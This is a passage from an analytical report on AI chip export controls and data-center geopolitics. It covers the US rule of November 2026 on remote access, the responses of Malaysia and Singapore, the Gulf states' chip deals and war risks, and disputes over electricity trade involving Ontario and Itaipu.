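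The terms of the licence are still secret, including what happens to it if the agreement fails. Those terms determine how much leverage the United States keeps. If the licence covers all 70,000 processors at once, Washington will have little to withhold after they arrive, apart from replacements and spare parts. If BIS approves them in batches, each batch gives Armenia another reason to keep to the agreement. The Commerce Department hasn't said publicly whether it can make an export licence depend on a diplomatic result.

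Constantin also points out that no public account explains what Azerbaijan received. A chip licence for Armenia gives Azerbaijan no direct reason to keep the peace, so Azerbaijan presumably got something else.

### How the rules for third countries changed

The United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, but Chinese companies could still buy the chips for subsidiaries in other countries. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) ended this. From November 17, 2023, exporters needed a licence to sell advanced AI chips to any company if it or its ultimate parent had its headquarters in Macau or an arms-embargoed country, wherever the chips were going. The more than twenty embargoed countries, which US rules call Country Group D:5, include China, Iran and North Korea.

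A Chinese cloud company's subsidiary in Malaysia therefore needed a licence to buy Nvidia's best chips, while a Malaysian company didn't. The Malaysian company could then rent its chips to the Chinese one over the internet. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that this was legal because BIS had concluded in 2009 that its export rules didn't cover selling computing capacity through the cloud, a position it confirmed in 2014.

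In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the US government tried to set worldwide rules for AI chip exports. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) sorted countries into tiers: eighteen close allies could buy chips almost freely, embargoed countries could expect a refusal, and most others, including Malaysia and Singapore, faced limits on how much compute they could import. The rule also controlled exports of the most advanced closed AI models. Most of its requirements were due to apply from May 15, 2025, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025).

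In May 2025, after protests from chip companies and several partner countries, the Trump administration announced that it wouldn't enforce the Biden administration's AI diffusion rule and would replace it. The replacement took a year and a half.

Under the tiers, a host country would have known roughly how many chips it could expect. Without them, governments that needed licences had to negotiate one by one. This gave American officials more room to bargain, since they could offer to approve more chips for Armenia without changing a published limit. But it left investors in countries such as Malaysia unsure what the next rule would be.

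The abandoned rule also caused legal confusion. The 2023 requirement for companies with Chinese headquarters was originally in its own section of the regulations. The January 2025 rule moved the part about the most powerful chips into the same section as the new worldwide licence requirement. When BIS stopped enforcing the worldwide requirement, exporters began to ask whether the older one still applied.

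BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on May 31, said that exporters still needed a licence to sell AI chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary in any country outside the United States. Genuine data center operators who otherwise followed the rules could keep using the chips they already had "until further notice". The guidance didn't cover renting.

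### The rule of November 16, 2026

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) on November 16, as President Trump was leaving for Asia to meet Xi Jinping. The interim final rule took effect on November 19, but BIS will accept comments until January 19, 2027, so some details could still change. The rule uses the US government's new term for AI, "super intelligence".

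BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations had never seen that happen with a BIS rule before, according to Stan's *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026). The Commerce Department was then under pressure after reports that it had ignored the smuggling of Nvidia chips to China, according to The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips as Trump heads to Asia* (2026).

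The rule now requires exporters to have a licence to send advanced AI chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, where the US government sees a higher than normal risk of diversion. They don't need one if they report the shipment and the chips are for a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States. The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

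The other part concerns customers and applies to data centers everywhere. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data center that provides a "significant volume" of computing power, directly or indirectly, to companies from embargoed countries or Macau. Data centers and chip sellers therefore have to investigate their customers, including who owns them.

BIS defines a significant volume as more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which combines a chip's speed with the bit length of the numbers it processes. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s, which would draw about a megawatt. OpenAI's Abilene site has more than a hundred times as many chips, all of a newer type. The threshold is low enough to cover almost any serious effort to train an AI model.

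Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes how the rule deals with some likely ways around this limit. An operator has to add up the chips in all its "linked" data centers, meaning those that share work as a single system. It also needs a licence if it imports chips for local customers and later rents them to a Chinese company above the limit. A Chinese company could probably still rent a few hundred chips at each of several unconnected sites, which would be enough to run models but not to train a large one.

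Commercial recommender systems, which choose what to show people on shopping sites and social media, are exempt from the customer requirement because BIS considers them less of a security threat. The exemption could let data centers in Southeast Asia keep a good deal of business, but its limits are hard to enforce. The chips that rank videos can also train other kinds of models, and the data center operator may be unable to see what a customer is using them for.

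The table shows how the requirements combine for new chips. It assumes that each AI developer rents more than the limit.

| Data center operator | Customer | Licence for new chips? |
|---|---|---|
| American company in Malaysia | Malaysian bank | No, but the exporter must report the shipment |
| American company in Malaysia | Chinese AI developer | Yes, because of the customer |
| Malaysian company in Malaysia | Malaysian bank | Yes, because of the country |
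| Malaysian company in Malaysia | Chinese AI developer | Yes, because of both |
| Malaysian company in Malaysia | Chinese shopping site's recommender system | Yes, because of the country |
| French company in France | French bank | No |
| French company in France | Chinese AI developer | Yes, because of the customer |
| Chinese company in France | Anyone | Yes, under the 2023 requirement |

The rule's text covers data centers "wherever located" that serve companies from the embargoed countries, which is why it matters so much in Malaysia. Some press accounts describe the rule differently. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026), for example, describes new restrictions on data centers located in the embargoed countries.

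Operators that already sold this much compute to Chinese companies have 90 days, or until February 17, 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster thinks some of the rule's claims about whether earlier rental deals were legal could be challenged.

BIS will decide these applications case by case, so Chinese companies may still be able to use data centers abroad. They could previously do so freely, but under the rule Washington can allow it, refuse it, or ask for something in return.

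The rule also puts pressure on governments by listing possible consequences for countries that tolerate evasion, including import restrictions, stricter licensing and a lower status in the US export control system. Malaysia sells a great deal to the United States besides data center services, so import restrictions could hurt industries unrelated to AI.

### Malaysia's data centers and their Chinese customers

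Malaysia has 117 data centers with a combined maximum demand of about 23,500 megawatts, the investment minister Johari Ghani told reporters on November 4. According to Mustaffa (2026), in *'Sudden chill amid a boom'*, data centers and cloud computing made up 35.2% of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026, or RM123.5 billion (roughly US$31 billion) for 86 projects.

Most of that electricity demand doesn't exist yet. Teoh's *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (2026) cites industry estimates that put the sector's capacity at only 1,400 megawatts, about 6% of the minister's figure. The two numbers may not measure quite the same thing, but the difference is so large that the minister's total must be mainly electricity the sites could use if they were finished and full. A former manager of a Malaysian project told Mustaffa that operators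 may have signed contracts for far more electricity than they needed, to lock in the price, and reserved half of it for Chinese clients.

Approvals of data center investment may also have been slowing before the new rule. Data centers made up RM95.8 billion, or 43.9%, of approved investment in the first half of the year. That leaves about RM28 billion for the third quarter, when their share was only about a fifth. A few large projects can change a quarter's total, so this isn't strong evidence that the boom peaked before November.

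The industry estimates that about half of the 1,400 megawatts serves the Chinese market. This is hard to check because Malaysia doesn't require data centers to disclose their final users. Nvidia requires its cloud partners to limit Chinese business to 49% of their services. If the estimate is right, many partners must be close to that limit, or other operators must be well above it.

Before the rule came out, American and Singaporean authorities were already investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, on suspicion of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed had reportedly made deals with Nvidia worth $12 billion. It rented data center space in Malaysia through a subsidiary, Speedmatrix.

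By November 13, three days before BIS released the rule, bankers said about half of financing deals for new data centers in Malaysia had stalled. They expected delays of up to six months, until Washington made its intentions clear. An investment banker told Teoh, "If the GPUs can't come in, you can't even offer any compute." YTL Power, a Malaysian company whose data center arm is an Nvidia partner, had lost an eighth of its market value within the week.

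The United States did considerable damage to Malaysia's data center business before it refused a single licence, because uncertainty about its export rules delayed many projects at once. Even a six-month delay is expensive for a large site. Uncertainty about a future rule can hurt a host country almost as much as the rule itself, and the United States loses very little by it.

### How Malaysia responded

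Malaysia already required permits for American AI chips leaving the country. Its position on Megaspeed changed within three days. On November 10 Johari Ghani said Speedmatrix wasn't under investigation, because there was no credible evidence and no foreign authority had made a formal request. On November 13 his ministry said it hadn't cleared the company and was checking with customs whether any chips had left Malaysia.

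On November 24 the United States put Megaspeed and six related entities on its trade blacklist, three of them listed under Malaysia. It cited a "significant risk" that they would help divert advanced computing hardware. The Malaysian ministry had its investment agency tell data center operators not to host the seven, rent them space or provide them services. Malaysia had also told its data centers to comply with the new chip rule, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026).

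Within two weeks, the Malaysian government went from seeing no reason to investigate Speedmatrix to telling operators to cut it off, although the allegations against Megaspeed were still unproven. Malaysia seems to have acted mainly because appearing to tolerate diversion had become so damaging. The United States was also its largest foreign investor in the first nine months of 2026, with about RM60 billion, compared with about RM38 billion each from China and Singapore.

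Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim took a firmer line in parliament on December 1, but he spoke mostly about chips that companies make in Malaysia, whereas the November rule's country licences concern chips imported for use there. Anwar said Malaysia would accept an American condition that chips made there by American companies go only to the United States, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). He said it wouldn't accept the same condition for companies from other countries, and that Chinese companies, for example, must remain free to invest in Malaysia and make chips for their own market.

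He had told President Trump this in Manila and described it as the current state of the negotiations, so it may not be final. On data centers, he said only that Malaysia had concerns about the restrictions but had to consider what American companies contributed. He mentioned a $15 billion Google project. He also said Malaysia had "no other choice" if it wanted to advance its semiconductor and electronics industries.

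Malaysia can more easily refuse American demands over chip manufacturing, because Chinese companies can bring their own money and customers. But its data centers depend on American-designed chips that it can't get elsewhere in comparable numbers, so it seems sensible for Anwar to resist on manufacturing and give way on data centers. He may also hope that concessions on American companies' chips will make Washington more generous with licences, though neither government has announced such an exchange.

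### How Singapore responded

Singapore was more cautious in public. Two ministries said in a joint statement that they were studying the measure, AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026) reports. The government also said it was in contact with American authorities about the details. It called the country a "trusted international business hub" and said it didn't condone companies using their links to Singapore to get around other countries' laws, according to Ang's *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (2026).

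A few days earlier, on November 12, Singapore's authorities had said that they "received limited information or assistance" from their American counterparts in a 2025 investigation into several companies, including Megaspeed. If that is accurate, Washington put Singapore on a list of diversion risks after giving it little help in investigating a suspected case. The rule threatens governments that tolerate evasion, but a government can't easily act against a company without evidence, and some of that evidence may be in the United States.

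Malaysia and Singapore had different concerns. Malaysia was worried about buildings, power contracts and bank loans, so it needed to get licences soon. Singapore, where Megaspeed was based, had suffered damage to its reputation as a safe place for foreign companies to do business, and arguing over how many chips it could import would have done little to repair that. Neither government told its companies to ignore the American rule.

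### The case for the rule

One problem the rule's supporters can point to is diversion. Epoch AI estimates that large numbers of chips have been smuggled into China, and trade records suggest that some of them passed through Malaysia. A licence lets American officials examine the buyer before the chips leave, which is much easier than trying to find the chips afterwards.

The other problem is that a Chinese company can train a model on rented chips in Malaysia and take the finished model home over the internet, which makes a ban on shipping the chips to China much less effective. Chinese companies reportedly turned to Southeast Asia for this reason after the United States blocked their direct purchases in 2022. BIS fears that models trained this way could help foreign militaries develop weapons or carry out cyberattacks.

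The argument about remote use seems stronger than the one about diversion. The law clearly had a gap, and the new requirement applies everywhere, so Chinese customers can't legally avoid it by moving from Malaysia to another host. The size of the smuggling problem is much less certain. Requiring a licence for Malaysia may also send smugglers to a country that isn't on the list, although the Commerce Secretary can add countries to it.

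Exempting American companies makes some sense as a security measure, because the US government can give them orders directly and punish them at home. The exemption also gives them a commercial advantage. A Malaysian operator now has to wait for a licence to import the chips it needs to serve a Malaysian bank, while an American company in Malaysia can import the same chips without one. Over time, American companies could come to control more of the country's compute, and the United States could then claim legal power over the operators as well as the chips.

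### The case against it

The most immediate objection is that hosts will lose customers. If about half of Malaysia's capacity serves China, as the industry estimates, some 700 megawatts of it may need an American licence or an exemption. The former project manager told Mustaffa that up to half of the future capacity companies have signed for in Southeast Asia "may not happen". Garekar (2026), in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, writes that the crackdown could end the region's data center boom.

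That may be too pessimistic. Some of the Chinese work consists of shopping and social media services, which the rule partly exempts. Data center companies say that demand still exceeds supply, so other customers could take part of the space. Samuel Tan, a property consultant in Johor, the state with most of the new projects, said that investors had become more selective but hadn't left. The worst losses will probably be at unfinished sites planned around a single large Chinese client.

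One objection is that, over the longer term, the rule will push countries towards Chinese chips. A host country that can't count on American licences has reason to want a second supplier, even one with worse chips, if only to get better terms from Washington. Chinese companies that can no longer rent Nvidia chips abroad also have more reason to buy Huawei's, which would give Huawei money to improve them.

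For now Huawei has too few chips to sell abroad, because it makes a small fraction of what Nvidia does and Chinese companies want those chips. Malaysia couldn't fill its data centers with Huawei chips next year even if it were willing to annoy the United States. The risk that countries hosting data centers will turn to other suppliers is greater over five or ten years, especially if Washington handles export licences so unpredictably that these countries decide to pay for an alternative before they need one.

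## What have the Gulf states gained and risked as hosts?

Since July 2026, G42, the main AI company in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), has been able to buy advanced AI chips without the American licence that Malaysian data center companies now need to import them. In return, the UAE promised to invest heavily in the United States and cut its AI ties with China. It also helped the United States in the war with Iran. Iranian attacks during the war damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain.

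### What the UAE and Saudi Arabia offer

Saudi Arabia and the UAE can both pay for data centers with state money and approve them quickly. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund owns Humain, the kingdom's AI company. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42, so he can negotiate for both the company and the state.

The Gulf states also have plenty of oil and gas, which, as Heyes points out, lets them run the energy-intensive cooling that data centers need in a desert. In any case, the heat lowers a site's value by less than 1% in the Carnegie model.

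Supplying enough electricity will be harder as the projects grow. The UAE plans a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. At full capacity, it could use as much power as a quarter of the country's current demand (Zanon 2026, *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*). That would be about a fifth of total demand with the campus included, close to the share that all data centers use in Ireland. The UAE can tell its state utilities to serve the campus first, but it will still need new power plants to keep everyone else supplied.

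Saudi Arabia bought some of its generating equipment before GE Vernova's order backlog grew much larger. The deals it announced with President Trump in May 2025 included $14.2 billion of gas turbines and other energy equipment from the company.

### The bargain of May 2025

Trump visited both countries that month. The US Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) sets out the plan for the Abu Dhabi campus. G42 would build it on ten square miles, with nuclear, solar and gas power, and American companies would help operate it. From there they could serve the nearly half of the world's population that lives within 3,200 kilometres of the UAE. The compute is reserved for large American cloud companies and other approved providers, and the two governments agreed to tighten checks on customers.

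The UAE also agreed to "invest in, build, or finance" American data centers "at least as large and as powerful as those in the UAE", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025). Epoch AI estimates that the campus's first gigawatt will cost about $38 billion. At that price, five gigawatts would cost $190 billion, and matching them in the United States would cost another $190 billion.

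The UAE may not have to pay the whole matching amount. The published wording doesn't specify how much of the money for each American data center must be Emirati, so a loan or a minority stake might count. The UAE would also earn a return on these investments, which makes them a much smaller concession than a $190 billion payment.

The matching promise supports a larger Emirati pledge to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. That is $140 billion a year from a country whose total direct investment there was $35 billion in 2023. Saudi Arabia pledged $600 billion, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic $600 Billion Investment Commitment* (2025), compared with existing direct investment of $9.5 billion. Direct investment leaves out most holdings of shares and bonds, so both countries had more money in the United States than these figures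 suggest. Even so, the pledges look more like goals than spending plans. The firmest AI item in the Saudi announcement was a plan by the company DataVolt to invest $20 billion in American data centers and energy.

The UAE also offered help with the chip supply chain. The American defence company RTX and Emirates Global Aluminium agreed to work on a gallium project, which could eventually reduce American dependence on China.

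The UAE wanted chips most. Reuters reported a preliminary agreement to let it import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, according to The Algemeiner's *Trump Announces $200 Billion in Deals During UAE Visit, AI Agreement Signed*. The White House and State Department didn't specify in their statements which chips would go to the campus, according to MEED's *US and UAE agree 5GW artificial intelligence campus*. At about two kilowatts per chip, 500,000 chips would use a gigawatt, so five years of imports could fill the five-gigawatt campus.

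In exchange, the UAE agreed to cut AI ties with China, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). "We are not hedging," its ambassador to Washington said in a statement quoted in the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*. The UAE probably gave up few chips, since Huawei had hardly any to export. But the agreement weakened its position in later talks, because a buyer that has ruled out Chinese chips can't credibly threaten to switch to them. The White House's Saudi announcement contains no comparable promise about China.

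### From 35,000 chips to unlimited purchases

In November 2025 the US Department of Commerce let G42 and Humain each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips (*Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*). That allowance of 35,000 was 7% of the yearly number reported in May. At two kilowatts per chip, G42's full allowance would use about 70 megawatts, roughly a third of the capacity of the campus's first phase. The approvals came with "rigorous security and reporting requirements" (Pietsch 2025, *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*). In May 2026, a year after the original deal, the UAE's ambassador confirmed that the first batch had arrived.

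To reassure Washington, G42 is testing a system that, according to the UAE Embassy, tracks every job on the company's AI chips. American officials could use it to check in real time that no unauthorised customer has access. This could help a good deal, but officials would still have to find out who owns each customer. Jacob Helberg, the State Department's under secretary for economic affairs, welcomed the system but called it voluntary, so G42 could presumably stop using it.

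The Iran war strengthened the UAE's case for more chips. After it began, Emirati officials went directly to the White House and asked for the kind of trade benefits India had gained as a defence partner, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war*, which draws on the Wall Street Journal.

The UAE got much of what it wanted on July 10. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), a new rule in the Federal Register, lets the Emirati government, G42, its subsidiary Core42 and eight American companies, including Microsoft and OpenAI, receive AI chips in the UAE without a licence. Other companies there still need one. The UAE also gained easier access to American military items, satellites and drone technology. The rule mentions the UAE's "key role" in Operation Epic Fury, the American name for the campaign against Iran.

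The permission for G42 and Core42 expires on April 6, 2027. If they haven't become American companies by then, they must apply to keep it. G42 plans to become an American company, according to the Journal's sources.

With this deadline, Washington can stop approving individual shipments and keep considerable leverage. It would have even more if G42 became an American company and had to obey U.S. orders. The UAE would keep control of the land and electricity but could lose control of the company it built to run its AI industry.

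The July permission also doesn't override American rules about who uses the chips. The November rule restricts renting large amounts of compute to Chinese companies, wherever the data center is, so G42 should still need a licence for a data center that does this.

The rule didn't give Saudi Arabia the same treatment, so Humain presumably still needs licences. The two countries had received identical chip approvals eight months earlier. The UAE's help in the war is the most obvious reason for the difference, although the UAE had also offered Washington more detailed security commitments.

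### What was running by December 2026

The campus's first 200 megawatts were due by the end of 2026, according to IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center* (2025). G42 was to pay for the buildings, and OpenAI and Oracle were to operate them. In December 2025, the head of the Emirati investment company Mubadala promised an earlier date, the third quarter of 2026, according to The National's *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (2025).

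On December 8, 2026, G42's data center company, Khazna, announced that it had finished the first two buildings. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reports that they were only then entering commissioning, the testing of equipment before use. *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reports that Khazna was also about to deliver a 100-megawatt site in Ajman. Epoch AI had found that this site was more than a year late.

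Some AI chips are already running in Saudi Arabia, but its largest projects are at an earlier stage. Evertiq's *AMD Instinct AI infrastructure goes live in Saudi Arabia* (2026) reports that chips from AMD, an American rival of Nvidia, are serving Humain's customers. MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026) and *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026) describe two sites that Humain has yet to complete. Humain also plans to add about 27,000 Nvidia chips, according to EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026).

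| Project or promise | What was announced | Latest position |
|---|---|---|
| Abu Dhabi campus | 5,000 megawatts | Buildings for 200 megawatts finished, now in testing |
| Nvidia chips for the UAE | 500,000 a year, in press reports | First batch arrived by May; approved buyers need no licence |
| Emirati investment in the US | $1.4 trillion over ten years | UAE reaffirmed its commitments in July |
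| Humain's venture with AMD and Cisco | Up to 1,000 megawatts by 2030 | First chips running; up to 250 megawatts more from 2027 |
| Oxagon campus, Saudi Arabia | 1,500 megawatts | Work has begun on the first 100 megawatts |
| Humain's Riyadh site | 100 megawatts, perhaps 200 later | Humain was seeking a builder in October |
| Humain's extra Nvidia chips | Up to 84 megawatts | First installations due by the end of 2026 |

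The finished buildings can hold 4% of the capacity planned for the Abu Dhabi campus. The UAE Embassy still promises 500 megawatts in 2026 on its website, which now looks impossible. But the first phase is fairly close to its original schedule despite the war. If its chips are running by March 2027, it will have taken 22 months from the announcement, the same as Carnegie's pre-war average for the UAE.

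### The argument in Washington

The deal's supporters see the Gulf as a source of money and electricity that American companies would otherwise lack. Brett McGurk, a former White House official, doubts that the United States can win the AI race without partners who have both. He now advises Cisco, a partner in the Abu Dhabi campus, so he has an interest in the project. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, stressed that American companies would operate the data centers and that the deal had strong protections against diversion.

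Another argument is that if the Gulf states build with American chips and software, they can offer American AI services to Africa and South Asia before Chinese companies do. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) calls this "compute diplomacy". It would work best over the next few years, while Huawei has few chips to spare.

*Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese* (Mattone, 2026) reports critics' worry that the UAE could rent its computing power to Beijing. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, told the Journal that being a great partner in the war didn't prove that the UAE could keep a data center secure. His objection seems right, because the American government rewarded military help with access to chips, and the two call for different kinds of trust. The monitoring system is better evidence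 of the UAE's reliability, if American officials can test it for themselves.

Some members of Congress object to financial ties between Emirati officials and the Trump family. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reports that MGX, a UAE-backed investment firm, used a digital currency from a company linked to the family to invest $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Under the July rule, the US government will "favorably review" licence applications involving MGX. Senator Elizabeth Warren wants Lutnick to testify about the rule, and Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove said it could be an illegal "pay-to-play scheme". The White House denies any conflict of interest.

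The UAE's help in the war could explain most of the July rule, even if there was no improper influence. It is less obvious why MGX in particular should get favourable treatment, and the rule contains no separate reason for it.

### Attacks on data centers

Iran began firing missiles and drones at Gulf countries that host American forces soon after the United States and Israel attacked it. The strikes on Amazon's three data centers came in March, and the company's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September.

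In March, Iran's Revolutionary Guards also reportedly declared that facilities in the region linked to 18 American technology companies, including Microsoft and Oracle, were legitimate targets. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video threatening the Abu Dhabi campus, with a map purportedly showing its location. Two people confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and has come under attack.

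By September the UAE was revising its plans for the campus, six people told Reuters. The first phase would probably go ahead with extra protection, and the rest would be spread across the country. Officials were considering underground buildings, blast-resistant concrete, extra power and cooling systems, and defences against missiles and drones. G42 told Reuters that work was progressing as planned.

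Spreading the campus out would limit the damage from any one attack, but each site would need its own power connection and protection. Separate sites would also be less suitable for training a single large model, but the UAE mainly advertised the campus as a place to run models for customers. The redesign might therefore cost more in construction and delay than in lost business.

Foreign companies haven't abandoned the region. A speaker at a technology forum in June said major companies "aren't going to walk away" (Combs, *UAE plans for AI unaffected by Iranian threat to region*, 2026). Plans made since the strikes are better evidence. In August, Amazon still expected to launch its Saudi cloud service in 2026 (Combs, *Saudi Arabia expands AI capacity with AMD and Cisco*, 2026). In October, Humain set aside 50 megawatts of its new Nvidia capacity for an unnamed American customer (The National,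 *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan*, 2026).

### What war risk does to a site's value

Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimated how the war might change the value of a 100-megawatt data center in the UAE. They warn that good data on the war's effects is scarce.

| | No war | Short war | Long war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction delay | None | Six months | One year |
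| Rise in construction costs, excluding computing equipment | None | 10% | 20% |
| Yearly war insurance, as a share of capital spending | None | 0.5% | 1% |
| Value compared with an American site | 3.5% higher | 1.7% lower | 7.8% lower |

In a long war, the UAE would drop from first to sixth among the ten countries, and a data center there would be worth about $1.1 billion less than it would be without a war. The delay in opening accounts for roughly half of that loss. Higher construction and insurance costs, including yearly cover against missiles, account for the rest.

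Insurance could cost much more than the model assumes. Many ordinary commercial policies exclude war damage, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that the price of war insurance in the Gulf rose nineteen-fold, to $5 million for $100 million of cover. If that is a yearly price, it is five times the rate in their long-war case. Epoch AI's cost estimate suggests that a 100-megawatt site costs about $3.8 billion. Insuring all of it at that rate would cost $190 million a year, roughly a month of the site's opening revenue. Few owners would pay that for long. They might insure only part of the site, or ask a Gulf government to cover the risk.

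The war also disrupted the ports of Jebel Ali and Fujairah, which the UAE needs for construction materials, and made it harder to attract skilled workers. Oxagon, on Saudi Arabia's Red Sea coast, has an advantage because ships can reach it without passing through the Strait of Hormuz.

Lower prices from customers could reduce a site's value more than any of these costs. If customers paid 5% less because the compute might suddenly become unavailable, a site could lose about 8.5% of its value, more than the entire effect of the short war.

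Any delay to the campus's first phase has been modest so far, which fits the short-war case better than the long-war case. The later phases could turn out much worse. Reuters couldn't establish how the new design would affect their cost or timing.

### Does a data center protect its host?

A Gulf government might hope that American data centers would give Washington another reason to defend it. By 2028 the first gigawatt of the campus could contain tens of billions of dollars' worth of buildings and equipment operated by OpenAI and Oracle. The companies' losses in an attack would certainly get attention in Washington.

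But the American data centers and troops already in the region didn't deter Iran from attacking. The Revolutionary Guards' list suggests that American ownership can make a data center a target. Iran would probably have attacked the UAE anyway because it hosts American forces, so the data centers seem to have given Iran more targets but not caused the war.

The United States could also manage without the campus's compute. The first 200 megawatts would power the equivalent of about 253,000 H100 chips, or 0.6% of the world's total in July 2026. The first gigawatt would power the equivalent of about two million, which would be less than 1% of the world's total in early 2028 if capacity keeps growing at its recent rate. American companies could move much of the work to other sites. Washington has stronger reasons to defend the UAE, including its air bases and the oil trade.

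The July rule also suggests that military cooperation helped the UAE get chips, but there is little sign yet that hosting them has brought it more military protection. The UAE would suffer more from losing the campus, because the first gigawatt is meant to be large enough to connect every government agency to advanced AI models. Officials are considering putting the most sensitive computing, such as the military's, inside mountains.

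## How does electricity become a dispute between states?

The Gulf states generate the electricity for their own data centers. Many other countries trade electricity with their neighbours, and a seller can threaten to raise the price or cut off the supply. This threat works differently from a threat to withhold chips.

### Why electricity differs from chips

A power company has to sell electricity almost as soon as it generates it, whereas a chip seller can store its stock until it finds another buyer and then fly it anywhere. Batteries hold only a few hours' supply, although a hydroelectric dam can save some water for later. Electricity also travels only along existing lines, and new ones take years to build, so an electricity exporter may have just one or two foreign customers.

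Stopping sales hurts a power exporter more than it hurts a chip seller in a shortage. An exporter that stops selling to a neighbour has to find more customers at home or run its plants less. The neighbour can usually get electricity from other plants on its own grid, though it will pay more.

Cutting off electricity exports takes effect at once, unlike a ban on new chips. The threat is strongest when the buyer has no spare power plants, for example during a cold spell.

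Data centers can affect these disputes by using up spare capacity, which makes it harder for a buyer to replace imported power. They can also give a country with surplus electricity a large customer at home that can sell its computing abroad over the internet.

### Ontario's one-day surcharge

On March 10, 2025, six days after President Trump imposed tariffs on Canada, the province of Ontario put a surcharge of $10 per megawatt-hour, about 25%, on the electricity it sells to New York, Michigan and Minnesota. Ontario's energy minister, Stephen Lecce, ordered the grid operator to keep the surcharge until "the threat of tariffs is eliminated for good", according to the Ontario Ministry of Energy and Electrification's *Letter from the Minister of Energy and Electrification* (2025). The province could change it "at any time and to any level".

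The next day, Trump said he would double tariffs on Canadian steel and aluminium to 50%. Hours later Ontario's premier, Doug Ford, suspended the surcharge after talking to Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, as Fortnam (2025) reports in *Ontario backs off electricity surcharge after Trump says he'll double tariffs*. The White House then left the metal tariffs at 25%.

Ford also got a meeting in Washington about the North American trade agreement. Quinn, in *Ontario Pausing US Electric Tariffs Pending Talks*, quotes him calling the offer of talks "an olive branch" and describing the surcharge as a tool he could use again. Ontario had demanded an end to the tariffs, but instead it got the meeting, and the United States dropped a threat it had made only after the surcharge began.

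The sums were small. Ontario exported just over 12 terawatt-hours to the United States in 2023, so the surcharge would have raised about $120 million a year. Axios' *Canadian leaders urge resolution amid energy trade war concerns* (2025) reports that Canada supplied less than 1% of the electricity on the main Midwestern grid in 2024, and Ontario less than half of that. Ontario would have risked much more by cutting off exports completely, because it sells about $700 million of electricity to the United States, according to The Narwhal.

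AI seems to have played no part in the dispute. Lecce's letter mentions homes, businesses and factories but not data centers. Even so, Ontario's exports average about 1,400 megawatts, nearly seven times what OpenAI's Abilene site was using in December 2025. If data centers use up the spare capacity on grids in the northern United States, Ontario's power will become harder to replace.

Ford repeated the threat in August 2026, during another round of the trade war. He told the Associated Press that Canada should be ready to cut off electricity and critical minerals, according to ABC News' *Ontario's premier* (2026). Two days later he said he wouldn't cut the power without the support of other premiers, Tsekouras (2026) reports in *'I can't do it alone'*. Their support mattered because American buyers could try to replace Ontario's electricity with more from Quebec or Manitoba.

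New England's grid operator didn't seem very worried about a cut in Canadian electricity, which it expected to have a largely financial effect, at least in typical weather, according to *US-Canada trade war threatens electricity imports, prices* (Walton, 2026). Ontario had also backed down within a day the first time, which gave the Americans some reason to doubt that Ford would follow through.

### Paraguay's half of the Itaipu dam

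AI matters much more in the talks between Brazil and Paraguay over Itaipu, a hydroelectric dam on their border. A treaty that took effect in 1973 entitles each country to half the dam's electricity. Paraguay has always used much less than its share and sells the rest to Brazil at preferential prices, as Fantin (2026) explains in *Como o acordo EUA-Paraguai em Itaipu afeta a energia no Brasil*.

Brazil and Paraguay finished paying for the construction of the Itaipu dam in 2023. Since then they have been renegotiating Annex C, the part of the Itaipu treaty that covers the dam's finances and the sale of surplus power. Paraguay's president, Santiago Peña, wants market prices for the surplus and a deal by the end of 2026.

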